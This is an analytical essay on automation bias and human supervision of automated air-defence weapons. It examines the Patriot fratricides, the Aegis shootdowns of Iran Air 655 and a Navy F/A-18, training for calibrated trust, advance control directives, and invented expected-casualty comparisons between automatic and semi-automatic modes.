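An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director in the F-18 case because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. In his view, the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

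Hawley's objection is convincing on the question of aborting. The director had seconds to doubt a track that two batteries had reported, after years in which the Army had discouraged such doubts. The objection is less convincing as a complete defence, because someone who controls several batteries can reasonably be expected to know which mode they are in, even without hindsight. But other directors would not have learned from one officer's reprimand that "ready" could now mean "fire".

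After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence and required specific permission for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a unit can get permission, so Hawley says the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop. In less than two weeks, trust in the system had gone from too much to almost none, and neither policy was based on which situations the Patriot handled well and which it handled badly.

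The Army later found better controls. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement but keeps the launchers ready. By 2020, according to Brookings, an Army manual allowed crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode. Crews could choose either mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically used automatic. This rule has a serious gap because it would not have protected the Tornado or the F-18, both of which the software had classified as missiles.

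Training changed less than the controls did. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 and taught crews to query the system's classifications. But when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley saw the test unit complete its training events without reaching the required standard, and similar mistakes were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The Army also tried out a larger command post, similar in concept to the one on a Navy cruiser, because it had accepted that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. More people and better displays evidently did not make up for weak training. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

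### How the Navy ran a similar system

The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as the Patriot. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the two to show how an organisation can shape its members' trust in a machine. The technical options are close:

| Function | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
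| The system identifies tracks | One automatic identification mode | Three functions that crews can switch on separately or together |
| The system picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" |
| The system fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" |

The two services used these options differently. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human. In 2002 the Army's guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. On a Navy ship, several trained sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the equipment for querying transponders might be faulty, and advised sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply.

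The Navy's approach gives a crew more chances to notice a mistake, and its separate identification functions let a captain automate one task without automating them all. But the same manual told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if it did not send the correct reply and time was short. A crew that followed this advice could have fired at the Tornado too. Scepticism about the equipment helps only if the crew has time to check or a safer default assumption.

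The Navy's record does not show that its approach is safer overall. In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner even though Aegis had correctly shown that it was climbing. More recently a Navy cruiser shot down a Navy fighter (TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). The comparison covers only a few accidents, and the two services had different missions and dealt with different traffic. The training manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it may reflect lessons from that accident more than earlier training.

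### West Point cadets and the public

Accidents can reveal misplaced trust, but they don't show how often people trust a system correctly. In May 2025, researchers ran an experiment on this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age who had also attended university.

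Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. After each answer, most participants received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

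In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed it and switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

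The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues count a failure to switch when the AI was right as algorithm aversion, and report rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These rates are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis includes nearly all of them (516). The researchers also say that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

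Cadets also responded to testing, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. A commander should want this response to testing, but the "tested" adviser in the experiment was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets had no way to check the claim about reliability. The same habit would serve an officer well if the test report were sound, but an officer who relied on a report that left out a serious fault would be badly misled.

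The study cannot show that West Point's training, which includes instruction in AI, explains the cadets' results. The cadets were much better at the task from the start. They got 77% of practice answers right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, but perhaps not for everything associated with them. The public sample came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned a small amount of course credit.

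The survey's results are harder to apply to an air-defence console. The cadets were students, the software only gave advice, and no weapon would fire whatever they answered. They also made their own judgement before they saw the AI's, whereas Patriot crews usually see the system's classification first, and in automatic mode the system can fire without their input. The survey could not test whether people fail to act when the system gives no alert, as when a crew doesn't notice that a wrong engagement is under way.

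The public sample came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn, published in 2024. It found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to automation bias, much as beginners in many fields overestimate their skill. If that applies to soldiers, a short introductory course could leave a crew more likely to over-trust a weapon than no course at all. But the study compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through a course. Very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

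There is less evidence on serving officers. In 2025 Paul Lushenko published an experiment on trust in AI within the US military, after a study of cadets' attitudes with Robert Sparrow. Kahn and colleagues report that participants in this work trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding" of how armed forces should use and oversee it. These attitudes are encouraging, but they do not show how the same people would behave if a missile seemed to be coming towards them. The Patriot crews might also have said in a survey that people should supervise the system carefully.

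### Predictable behaviour and deeper trust

All these studies treat trust as depending on how often the machine is right. Heather Roff and David Danks argue in *Trust but Verify* (2018) that this is only one kind of trust, which depends on predictable behaviour and suits a rifle or a lift. People also trust a comrade in a deeper way, because they understand what the comrade values, believes and tends to do, and so can rely on them in situations new to both.

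Roff and Danks think that a weapon worth calling autonomous will adapt to complex and changing conditions, so it will not be predictable enough for the first kind of trust. Soldiers would need the deeper kind, but they get no chance to develop it because of how armed forces buy weapons, train people and deploy them. Corn makes a similar point with the comparison to a new replacement.

The Patriot's designers built priorities into it that a crew can learn, though these are not values in the ordinary sense. For example, they set broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, accepting a greater risk of firing at an aircraft to reduce the risk of missing a missile. A crew that understood this priority could have predicted the Tornado shootdown without ever having seen such a mistake, which would have been impossible from the system's success rate alone.

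This also suggests that the two kinds of trust are less separate than Roff and Danks make them. Knowing why a machine behaves as it does is valuable mainly because it helps a crew predict what it will do in new conditions. Comparing a machine to a comrade can mislead, because a comrade who has been dependable for a year will probably be much the same tomorrow, while a software update can change a weapon overnight. Soldiers who feel loyal to a machine may also be slower to doubt it.

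### What crews need to practise

In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) draw on research on automation to recommend something close to Roff and Danks's deeper trust. They want crews to learn how reliable the system is, why it fails, and which situations make failure more likely. Crews can then develop "situation-specific" trust, relying on the system for some tracks and checking it carefully for others.

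Much of the research they review concerns machines that are nearly always right. People stop checking them, so the rare failures do more damage. A later review of automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also found that people made more errors when their automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Long runs of success are therefore poor training, even when the success is real. Warning people what a system's faults are and what causes them helps them manage an imperfect system, but one of the studies found that below about 75% reliability they did better with no automation.

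Crews also need to see many different failures. If every exercise after the F-18 shootdown included a false missile track, crews would soon learn to recognise that particular fault, but the next one might involve a friendly drone or a label on the wrong track. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams for Air*, warn against treating the surprises of 2003 as a complete list. They want crews to remember that the system is usually right, and to be able to work out what is happening when it may not be.

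A simulator can show a crew more failures in an afternoon than they would meet in years on watch, but this can lead them to trust the system too little. If half of the missile tracks in an exercise are false, crews may get very good at spotting them but then hesitate over a real missile because they expect false ones. Instructors should therefore teach crews how to recognise a fault separately from how common faults are. They could also include long stretches in which the system is right and the correct decision is to let it fire.

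Practice without feedback may only make a crew more confident. After an exercise, the crew can find out what each track really was, and an expert can explain why a decision was good or bad. The crew needs both, because the result of a decision doesn't always reflect how sound it was. If a unit counts completed drills as success, as Patriot units did before 2003, its crews can also become more confident without getting better at judging tracks.

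When Hawley and colleagues compared training in 2006, a US Army officer could qualify to control Patriot engagements after about eight months. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training and service in a unit, and an American air traffic controller handling aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months. Israeli crews also took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that either model is right, and they give no figures to show that longer preparation led to fewer wrong engagements. But eight months is far less than the two years or so of full-time practice that research on expertise suggests for such a job.

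The Army has tried some of these methods on a small scale. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School built a course around deliberate practice, in which people repeatedly tackle hard cases with coaching, and tried it with soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Armed Forces Journal reported good results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. It also kept moving soldiers to new posts before they became experts.

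It is still unclear whether people should first learn to identify tracks with little or no automation. Hawley and colleagues raise the possibility because a highly automated system may hide the information a beginner would learn from. Learning this way would also help with Vallor's worry about moral deskilling. But someone who is skilled at doing a job by hand is not necessarily good at supervising a machine that does it.

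A qualified air traffic controller who moves to a different centre has to train on the job again, because the routes and traffic are different. Similarly, if the warship's crew learned to rely on the automatic mode in the open ocean, the captain should not assume that they know how far to trust it under a civil air route. Before the ship gets there, the crew could rehearse with recorded traffic from the area.

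## Whether a person can stop a wrong attack in time

To stop a wrong engagement in automatic mode, even a well-trained crew must notice that the system is about to engage, understand what the track really is, decide to overrule the system, and press the right control. If any of these steps takes too long, the attack goes ahead. In semi-automatic mode, the same delay can cause the crew to miss a threat.

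### How many seconds there are

In *Trust in the Machine*, US Navy commander Montgomery (2019) imagines a US destroyer in the South China Sea whose Aegis air-defence system needs an operator's permission to fire. Chinese anti-ship missiles approach at Mach 3, roughly 1,000 metres per second, and the crew has less than five seconds left when the alarm sounds. The scenario is fictional, but China has installed missiles of this type in the area. Montgomery uses the scenario to argue that US policy on human judgement rests on outdated assumptions about how much time people have.

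The radar of the warship off the hostile coast can detect a missile flying close to the sea at about 27 kilometres. At the same speed of Mach 3, the missile arrives 27 seconds later. Suppose the captain wants to hit it at least 5 kilometres from the ship. The missile reaches that point 22 seconds after detection, and an interceptor that averages 700 metres per second needs about 7 seconds to get there, so the ship must launch within 15 seconds of detection. The table compares this with the slower missile that takes 90 seconds to arrive, assuming that the crew needs five seconds to see whether an interceptor has missed.

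| Seconds after detection | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Latest launch that leaves time for a second try | 49 | None |
| Latest launch for a single try | 66 | 15 |
| Missile reaches the ship | 90 | 27 |

Detection, decision and launch all have to fit within those 15 seconds. When the cruiser *Vincennes* fired on an aircraft in 1988, 17 seconds passed between the captain turning the firing key and the first missile leaving the ship. A crew with that equipment would have been too late against the faster missile even if it had decided instantly. Modern ships may be quicker, but a person on one still has little time to decide.

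A sailor who is waiting to veto a shot may have even less time, perhaps a second or two if the system fires as soon as it classifies a track as a missile. A system that waited until the latest safe moment would give the sailor up to a minute against the slower missile, but would leave no time for a second try. Some interceptors can be called off in flight, though in this example the flight lasts only 7 seconds.

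### Watching a system that is nearly always right

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and press a key when it made an occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, cites later research that links boredom and low engagement to mind-wandering, reduced effort, sticking with a plan that no longer fits, and overlooking things in plain view.

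A reliable system's errors may be much rarer than Mackworth's double steps. If a sailor checks ten of its classifications on each watch and one in 1,000 is wrong, the sailor will encounter an error about once every 100 watches.

A supervisor can also do harm by stopping correct engagements. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sailor stops half of all wrong engagements and mistakenly stops 1% of correct ones. If one engagement in 1,000 is wrong, then in every 1,000 engagements the sailor will prevent, on average, half a wrong one and block about ten correct ones. If 18% are wrong, as with the US Patriots in 2003, the same sailor will prevent 90 wrong engagements and block about eight correct ones. The captain therefore needs a supervisor much more under a busy air route than during a raid in otherwise empty airspace.

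Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells the pilot to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. But the Navy has much better grounds for trusting the flight computer than a captain has for trusting an automatic mode in unfamiliar traffic, because catapult launches are much alike and no enemy is trying to confuse the computer.

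Devitt suggests that an autonomous vessel's log could condense uneventful hours and draw a person's attention to changes or ambiguity. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat, already works somewhat like this, with a remote operator taking over to avoid collisions. Such a log should help with boredom, but it depends on the machine detecting that something is unusual, so it would not alert anyone when the machine makes an error with high confidence.

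### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq War, the U.S. Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. A person decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous engagement. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the system's recordings to reconstruct, second by second, what the crew could have seen.

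The crew of the USS *Vincennes* had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS *Stark* the year before. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civil aircraft, and US intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. When Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes later than any scheduled departure, the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats.

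| Time (GMT) | Distance | Height recorded by Aegis | On the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | 900 feet | The radar detects the airliner, and the crew labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 63 km | 6,160 feet | A sailor sees a military transponder code and announces an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 54 km | 7,000 feet | The ship reports an F-14 and asks its headquarters to agree to an attack at 37 km |
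| 06:52 | 37 km | 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 30 km | 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, a petty officer begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | 21 km | 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 15 km | 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The crew believed it was facing an F-14 largely because of the transponder code. The sailor had pointed a transponder reader at the airliner as it took off. The reader did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The investigators thought the reader could have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather was carrying signals unusually far. Aegis never recorded that code for the airliner.

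The mistake about height came later. The petty officer reported the height correctly until the airliner was about 28 kilometres away, but reported that it was descending in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided. By the end he was reportedly shouting. The captain's trusted adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the readout on his own console, which would have shown the height increasing. The captain could not see the height on the large screens because they did not display it.

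The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. For much of that time he was watching the speedboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, loose gear fell in the control room. The *Vincennes* broadcast repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency.

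Some people doubted that the aircraft was a fighter. One officer on the *Vincennes* jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the nearby frigate *Sides*, two sailors recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims, and the frigate's captain judged that it was not a threat. The crew of the *Sides* had fewer distractions, and the aircraft was not heading for their ship.

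The investigators concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received and that nobody had been negligent. They also wrote that if he had relied only on his computer system, he "might not have engaged". His superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at the airliner's true height could still have attacked. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal".

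### Did the crew reject the data, or did the display mislead them?

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist advised the investigators on why the crew's reports differed from the recordings. The resulting explanation, called "scenario fulfillment," was that once the petty officer was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding puts more of the blame on the display. Aegis showed an aircraft's current altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. To find out, operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on a scratch pad during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had served on ships with earlier systems. In the 1970s he pushed unsuccessfully for an indicator showing the rate of change in altitude.

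The airliner's track number may have caused confusion too. The *Vincennes* first assigned it 4474, but Aegis automatically adopted 4131, the number used by the *Sides*. 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. According to a reconstruction that Ding cites, that aircraft was coming in to land on a carrier, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have learned that it was descending.

The investigators' timeline partly supports this theory. A crew member looked up 4474 for five seconds while the Navy aircraft was flying at 448 knots. One sailor later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, although Aegis had recorded about 380. But 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after that check, apparently before the petty officer's crucial reports. The mix-up may have led some of the crew to think the airliner was descending, but it does not easily explain why the petty officer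 kept reporting a descent. He may have read out the decreasing distance instead of the altitude, a possibility that both the investigators and Ding mention.

The two explanations are compatible, because a display that requires mental arithmetic under fire makes it easier for people to see what they expect. The false transponder code was also partly a design problem, since the transponder reader stayed aimed at the airfield while the airliner flew away. Crowe himself recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

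But no fault in the display explains why the captain's adviser did not look at his own readout. A captain who gives one sailor a hold-fire switch should therefore check that the sailor can see the facts most likely to reveal a mistake, such as whether a track is climbing. A second person should read those facts independently rather than repeat what they heard over the headset.

### The *Gettysburg* and its own side's jets

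The US Navy had been improving Aegis for decades when the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg*, in the Red Sea, mistook two US F/A-18s for Houthi anti-ship missiles from Yemen and fired on them early on 22 December 2024. The jets were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

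The crew had poor information. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigators, who found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly during the deployment. The sailors on watch did not know it was faulty that night. The data link that shares tracks between ships and aircraft had also been unreliable, and was down for about three hours earlier in the evening. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was supposed to direct. Observers on board believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

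Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to break off or hold fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch. The delay mattered less for those two jets than for any others that might have been approaching. It also shows that people can be slow to act even when the evidence of a mistake is very clear.

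The investigators judged the *Gettysburg*'s captain more harshly than earlier investigators had judged Rogers. They found that the captain's decision to fire was not prudent given all the information available to him, and that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. Rogers's investigators had concentrated on what his crew told him. The stricter standard seems right for faults that build up over weeks, because a captain has time to ask about them. Others were also at fault. The fleet commander wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk in the carrier group, and the Navy found that problems with the identification software affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

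### Approving targets that software recommends

When software only recommends a target such as a building, officers could usually take longer to decide than a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, because the building will still be there the next day. If they have only seconds to approve the attack, that is often because their own side has chosen to work that fast.

The Maven software supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran in 2026, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The campaign also brought attention to a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's opinion that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. No published investigation is known to have established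 whether AI helped select the school, or whether an officer approved a machine's recommendation without checking it. Maven's wide use makes it plausible that the software had some part in planning the strike, but does not show that it caused the mistake.

At a congressional hearing on military AI and human rights on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists staff of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment among the witnesses.

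Approval can become a formality because careful checks take much longer. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour. If the officer spends ten minutes comparing each one with a recent photograph from another source, the rate falls to six an hour, and the force needs 30 times as many officers to keep the same pace. A commander who wants real checks must provide the extra staff or accept fewer strikes.

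The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is more demanding than the bill's general requirement of "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", which an officer might satisfy by clicking a button. The second source would still have to be independent of the software, which an analyst using the same outdated list of army depots would not be.

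The bill might do little to prevent a warship from mistakenly attacking an airliner. It covers intentionally lethal uses of force, and a captain who activates automatic mode against missiles does not intend to kill anyone aboard an airliner.

### Deciding in advance

If people cannot judge well in the seconds before an attack, they could do more of the judging beforehand. Devitt proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. With expert advice and without time pressure, a commander would set out what an autonomous system may do in specified future conditions. The directive would work as an explicit contract, so investigators could later check whether everyone had kept to it.

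The people responsible would first have to use training, simulations, exercises and trials to learn how the system behaves. Planners would slow down a simulation of a very fast system so that people could work through each decision. They would speed up a simulation of a slow system, such as an uncrewed vessel on a long underwater patrol. For a swarm, they would run many simulated missions and study how much the results varied.

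Devitt offers a method, and leaves the specific prohibitions and limits for others to write. For the warship, a directive might include these:

- Automatic mode ends after 20 minutes unless the captain renews it.
- The system does not fire into the civil air route above 3,000 metres.
- It does not fire at a track that has been climbing steadily for a minute.
- If the transponder reader or data link fails, the system returns to semi-automatic mode and sounds an alarm.

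Software that enforced the second or third rule on the *Vincennes* would have blocked the attack on Flight 655, whatever the crew believed, because Aegis had the correct altitude. But an enemy pilot who learned the rules could get around them by climbing first or approaching along the air route. Crowe thought an attacker would probably prefer to fly in an air corridor if this confused the target.

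On the *Gettysburg*, the fourth rule's return to semi-automatic mode would not have stopped the attack, because a person decided to fire, but its alarm could have alerted the new watch to the ship's faulty identification equipment. The rule also would not cover a fault in the targeted aircraft's equipment, like the one in the Tornado that a Patriot shot down in 2003.

Automatic shutdown is safest where stopping does little harm. If a drone loses contact while searching a road, it can land or crash in an empty field, and its commander loses one drone. A ship that drops out of automatic mode during a raid may lose its crew, and an enemy could trigger the shutdown by jamming the data link. The captain therefore has to decide beforehand which failures should end automatic mode and which should only sound an alarm.

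Advance decisions can also be wrong. Under the standing instructions in the Gulf in 1988, ships labelled every track originating in Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so Flight 655 was a suspect before anyone had looked at its behaviour. Crowe thought that even without the mistaken F-14 report, the crew would probably have treated the airliner the same way. Crist later ordered the instructions corrected.

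The comparison with medicine has limits too. A patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk, including airline passengers who have not agreed to it. A doctor can also follow the intent of the document in situations it does not mention, which Biggar thinks an autonomous weapon cannot do. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for such contracts to work, and accepts that a contract may not explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly.

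Someone has to notice when the conditions behind a directive no longer hold, such as when an airline changes its route or the enemy starts using a new decoy. People are better suited to this than to vetoing individual shots, because they often have minutes or hours to do it. The captain could assign an officer who is not working a weapons console to check the directive against the latest flight schedules and equipment reports, and authorize that officer to switch off automatic mode.

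## How to compare the risk of firing with the risk of not firing

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the US Navy frigate *Stark*, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf. Both hit, less than a minute apart, killing 37 sailors. The crew fired none of the ship's weapons, including the Phalanx gun, its last defence against missiles.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters three days later that he normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might fire at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He said the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

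The Navy's investigators found that the gun was in "stand-by" throughout the attack, according to the copy of their report that the U.S. Navy (2018) released. Nobody had switched it even to manual. Its operator had gone to the toilet about 20 minutes before the missiles hit, without telling the officer running the watch. That officer thought the ship was at a lower state of readiness than the captain did, and expected the fighter to fly past. The gun also had an intermittent fault from a badly connected wire. The crew had not fired it since 22 March, and mistakenly believed they could practise with it only in an approved gunnery area. These facts suggest a lapse in routine more than a judgement about risk, and the investigators accused Brindel of "laxness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

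The crew had some reason to feel safe, because Iraq had flown 330 similar missions in nine months without attacking a US warship, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. But Iraqi pilots had hit 40 other ships in that time. Even if all 330 flights had passed near a US ship, the rule of three would still allow an almost 1% chance of a missile attack per flight, which is more than enough to justify keeping a sailor at the gun's console.

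Automatic mode alone might not have saved the *Stark*, because the missiles approached near the edge of the gun's field of fire and the ship would probably have had to turn as well. The investigators concluded that the ship's weapons, properly used, could have defended it "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit". Brindel later replied that the ship's radars and electronics had not worked as advertised (Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*).

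People also disagreed about whether automatic mode would have been prudent. Colonel Harry Summers (1987), in *Stark Tragedy*, argued that Brindel would have been "derelict" to use it with so many friendly aircraft in the area. Industry sources answered that a crew could program the gun to react only to objects moving as fast as a missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. That setting would spare helicopters but might not spare jets, many of which can match an Exocet's speed of about 600 miles per hour. Neither side estimated how many missiles automatic mode would stop or how often it would fire at the wrong aircraft, so nobody can say which side was right.

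### The choice of mode in numbers

The warship off the hostile coast faces the same choice. The figures here are invented. The captain expects 1,000 friendly or civilian tracks during the night and a 5% chance that the enemy will fire one missile. In automatic mode, the system stops 90% of missiles and wrongly engages one in 100,000 of the other tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the system and crew together stop 60% of missiles and wrongly engage one in a million of the other tracks.

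| Expected number per night | Automatic | Semi-automatic | Effect of choosing automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile hits | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020 | 0.015 fewer |
| Wrong engagements | 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.010 | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.001 | 0.009 more |

If a missile hit and a wrong engagement are equally bad, automatic mode is better. But if automatic mode's true error rate is one in 20,000, it would cause 0.05 wrong engagements a night, 0.049 more than semi-automatic mode, and the captain should choose semi-automatic.

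The two modes carry equal risk when the error rate in automatic mode is about one in 62,500. By the rule of three, testers would need almost 190,000 trials without an error to show that the rate was lower. The crew's experience would not settle the question either, because even at an error rate of one in 20,000, about 95 nights out of 100 would pass without a wrong engagement.

More generally, automatic mode is better when

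*q* × *S* × *H* > *N* × *E* × *W*

Here *q* is the chance of a missile, *S* is the extra share of missiles that automatic mode stops, and *H* is the harm from a hit. *N* is the number of friendly and civilian tracks, *E* is the increase in the error rate, and *W* is the harm from a wrong engagement. In the original example, *S* is 0.3 and *E* is 0.000009. If *H* and *W* are equal, the captain should prefer semi-automatic mode when the chance of a missile is below 3%, or when there are more than about 1,670 tracks. The right mode can therefore change during a single watch even if the weapon does not.

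### How much each life counts

A hit and a wrong engagement are rarely equally bad. The attack on the *Stark* killed 37 people, the *Vincennes*' shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 killed 290, and the Patriot that hit the British Tornado killed two. A missile that sank a larger ship might kill 300. The table uses these numbers to calculate expected deaths per night in the example, assuming every wrong engagement is of the same kind.

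| Deaths from a missile hit | Deaths from a wrong engagement | Deaths that automatic mode prevents | Deaths it adds at 1 in 100,000 | Deaths it adds at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 sailors | 2 friendly aircrew | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 37 sailors | 290 people on an airliner | 0.56 | 2.6 | 14 |
| 300 sailors | 290 people on an airliner | 4.5 | 2.6 | 14 |

Automatic mode saves lives at either error rate when only friendly fighters are at risk, and it increases deaths at either rate when airliners are at risk and a hit would kill 37 sailors. Whether it saves lives depends on the error rate only in the last row.

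Real traffic is mixed. If the system has the lower error rate and is equally likely to misidentify any track, and a hit would kill 37 sailors, automatic mode loses more lives than it saves once airliners make up more than about a fifth of the traffic.

The table counts every life equally, but the captain may have reasons not to. Sailors, unlike airline passengers, have accepted some danger, which is one reason many ethicists object to moving risk from soldiers to civilians. If each civilian death counts double, the 2.6 in the last row becomes 5.2, and semi-automatic mode is better at both error rates. A captain who feels a special duty to the crew might instead give sailors' lives more weight. In the middle row, each sailor would have to count almost five times as much as a passenger for automatic mode to be better.

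Allied aircrew are hard to place on this scale. They accepted the risks of war, but not necessarily the risk of an ally's missile. A count of deaths also leaves out how their government may respond to a shootdown, such as by withdrawing its aircraft or closing its bases.

The law also limits how a captain can use these sums. Nobody may fire at a track they know to be an airliner, however many sailors it might save. The rule on doubt can also rule out automatic mode even when it would reduce expected deaths. Suppose the ship is an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people aboard, all of whom would die if a missile hit. At an error rate of one in 20,000, automatic mode would prevent 75 expected deaths and add 14. But each night it would fire, on average, at 0.05 friendly or civilian aircraft and at no more than 0.05 missiles, so at least half of its targets would be friendly or civilian aircraft.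 If most of those aircraft were airliners, a reasonable commander probably could not accept that much doubt.

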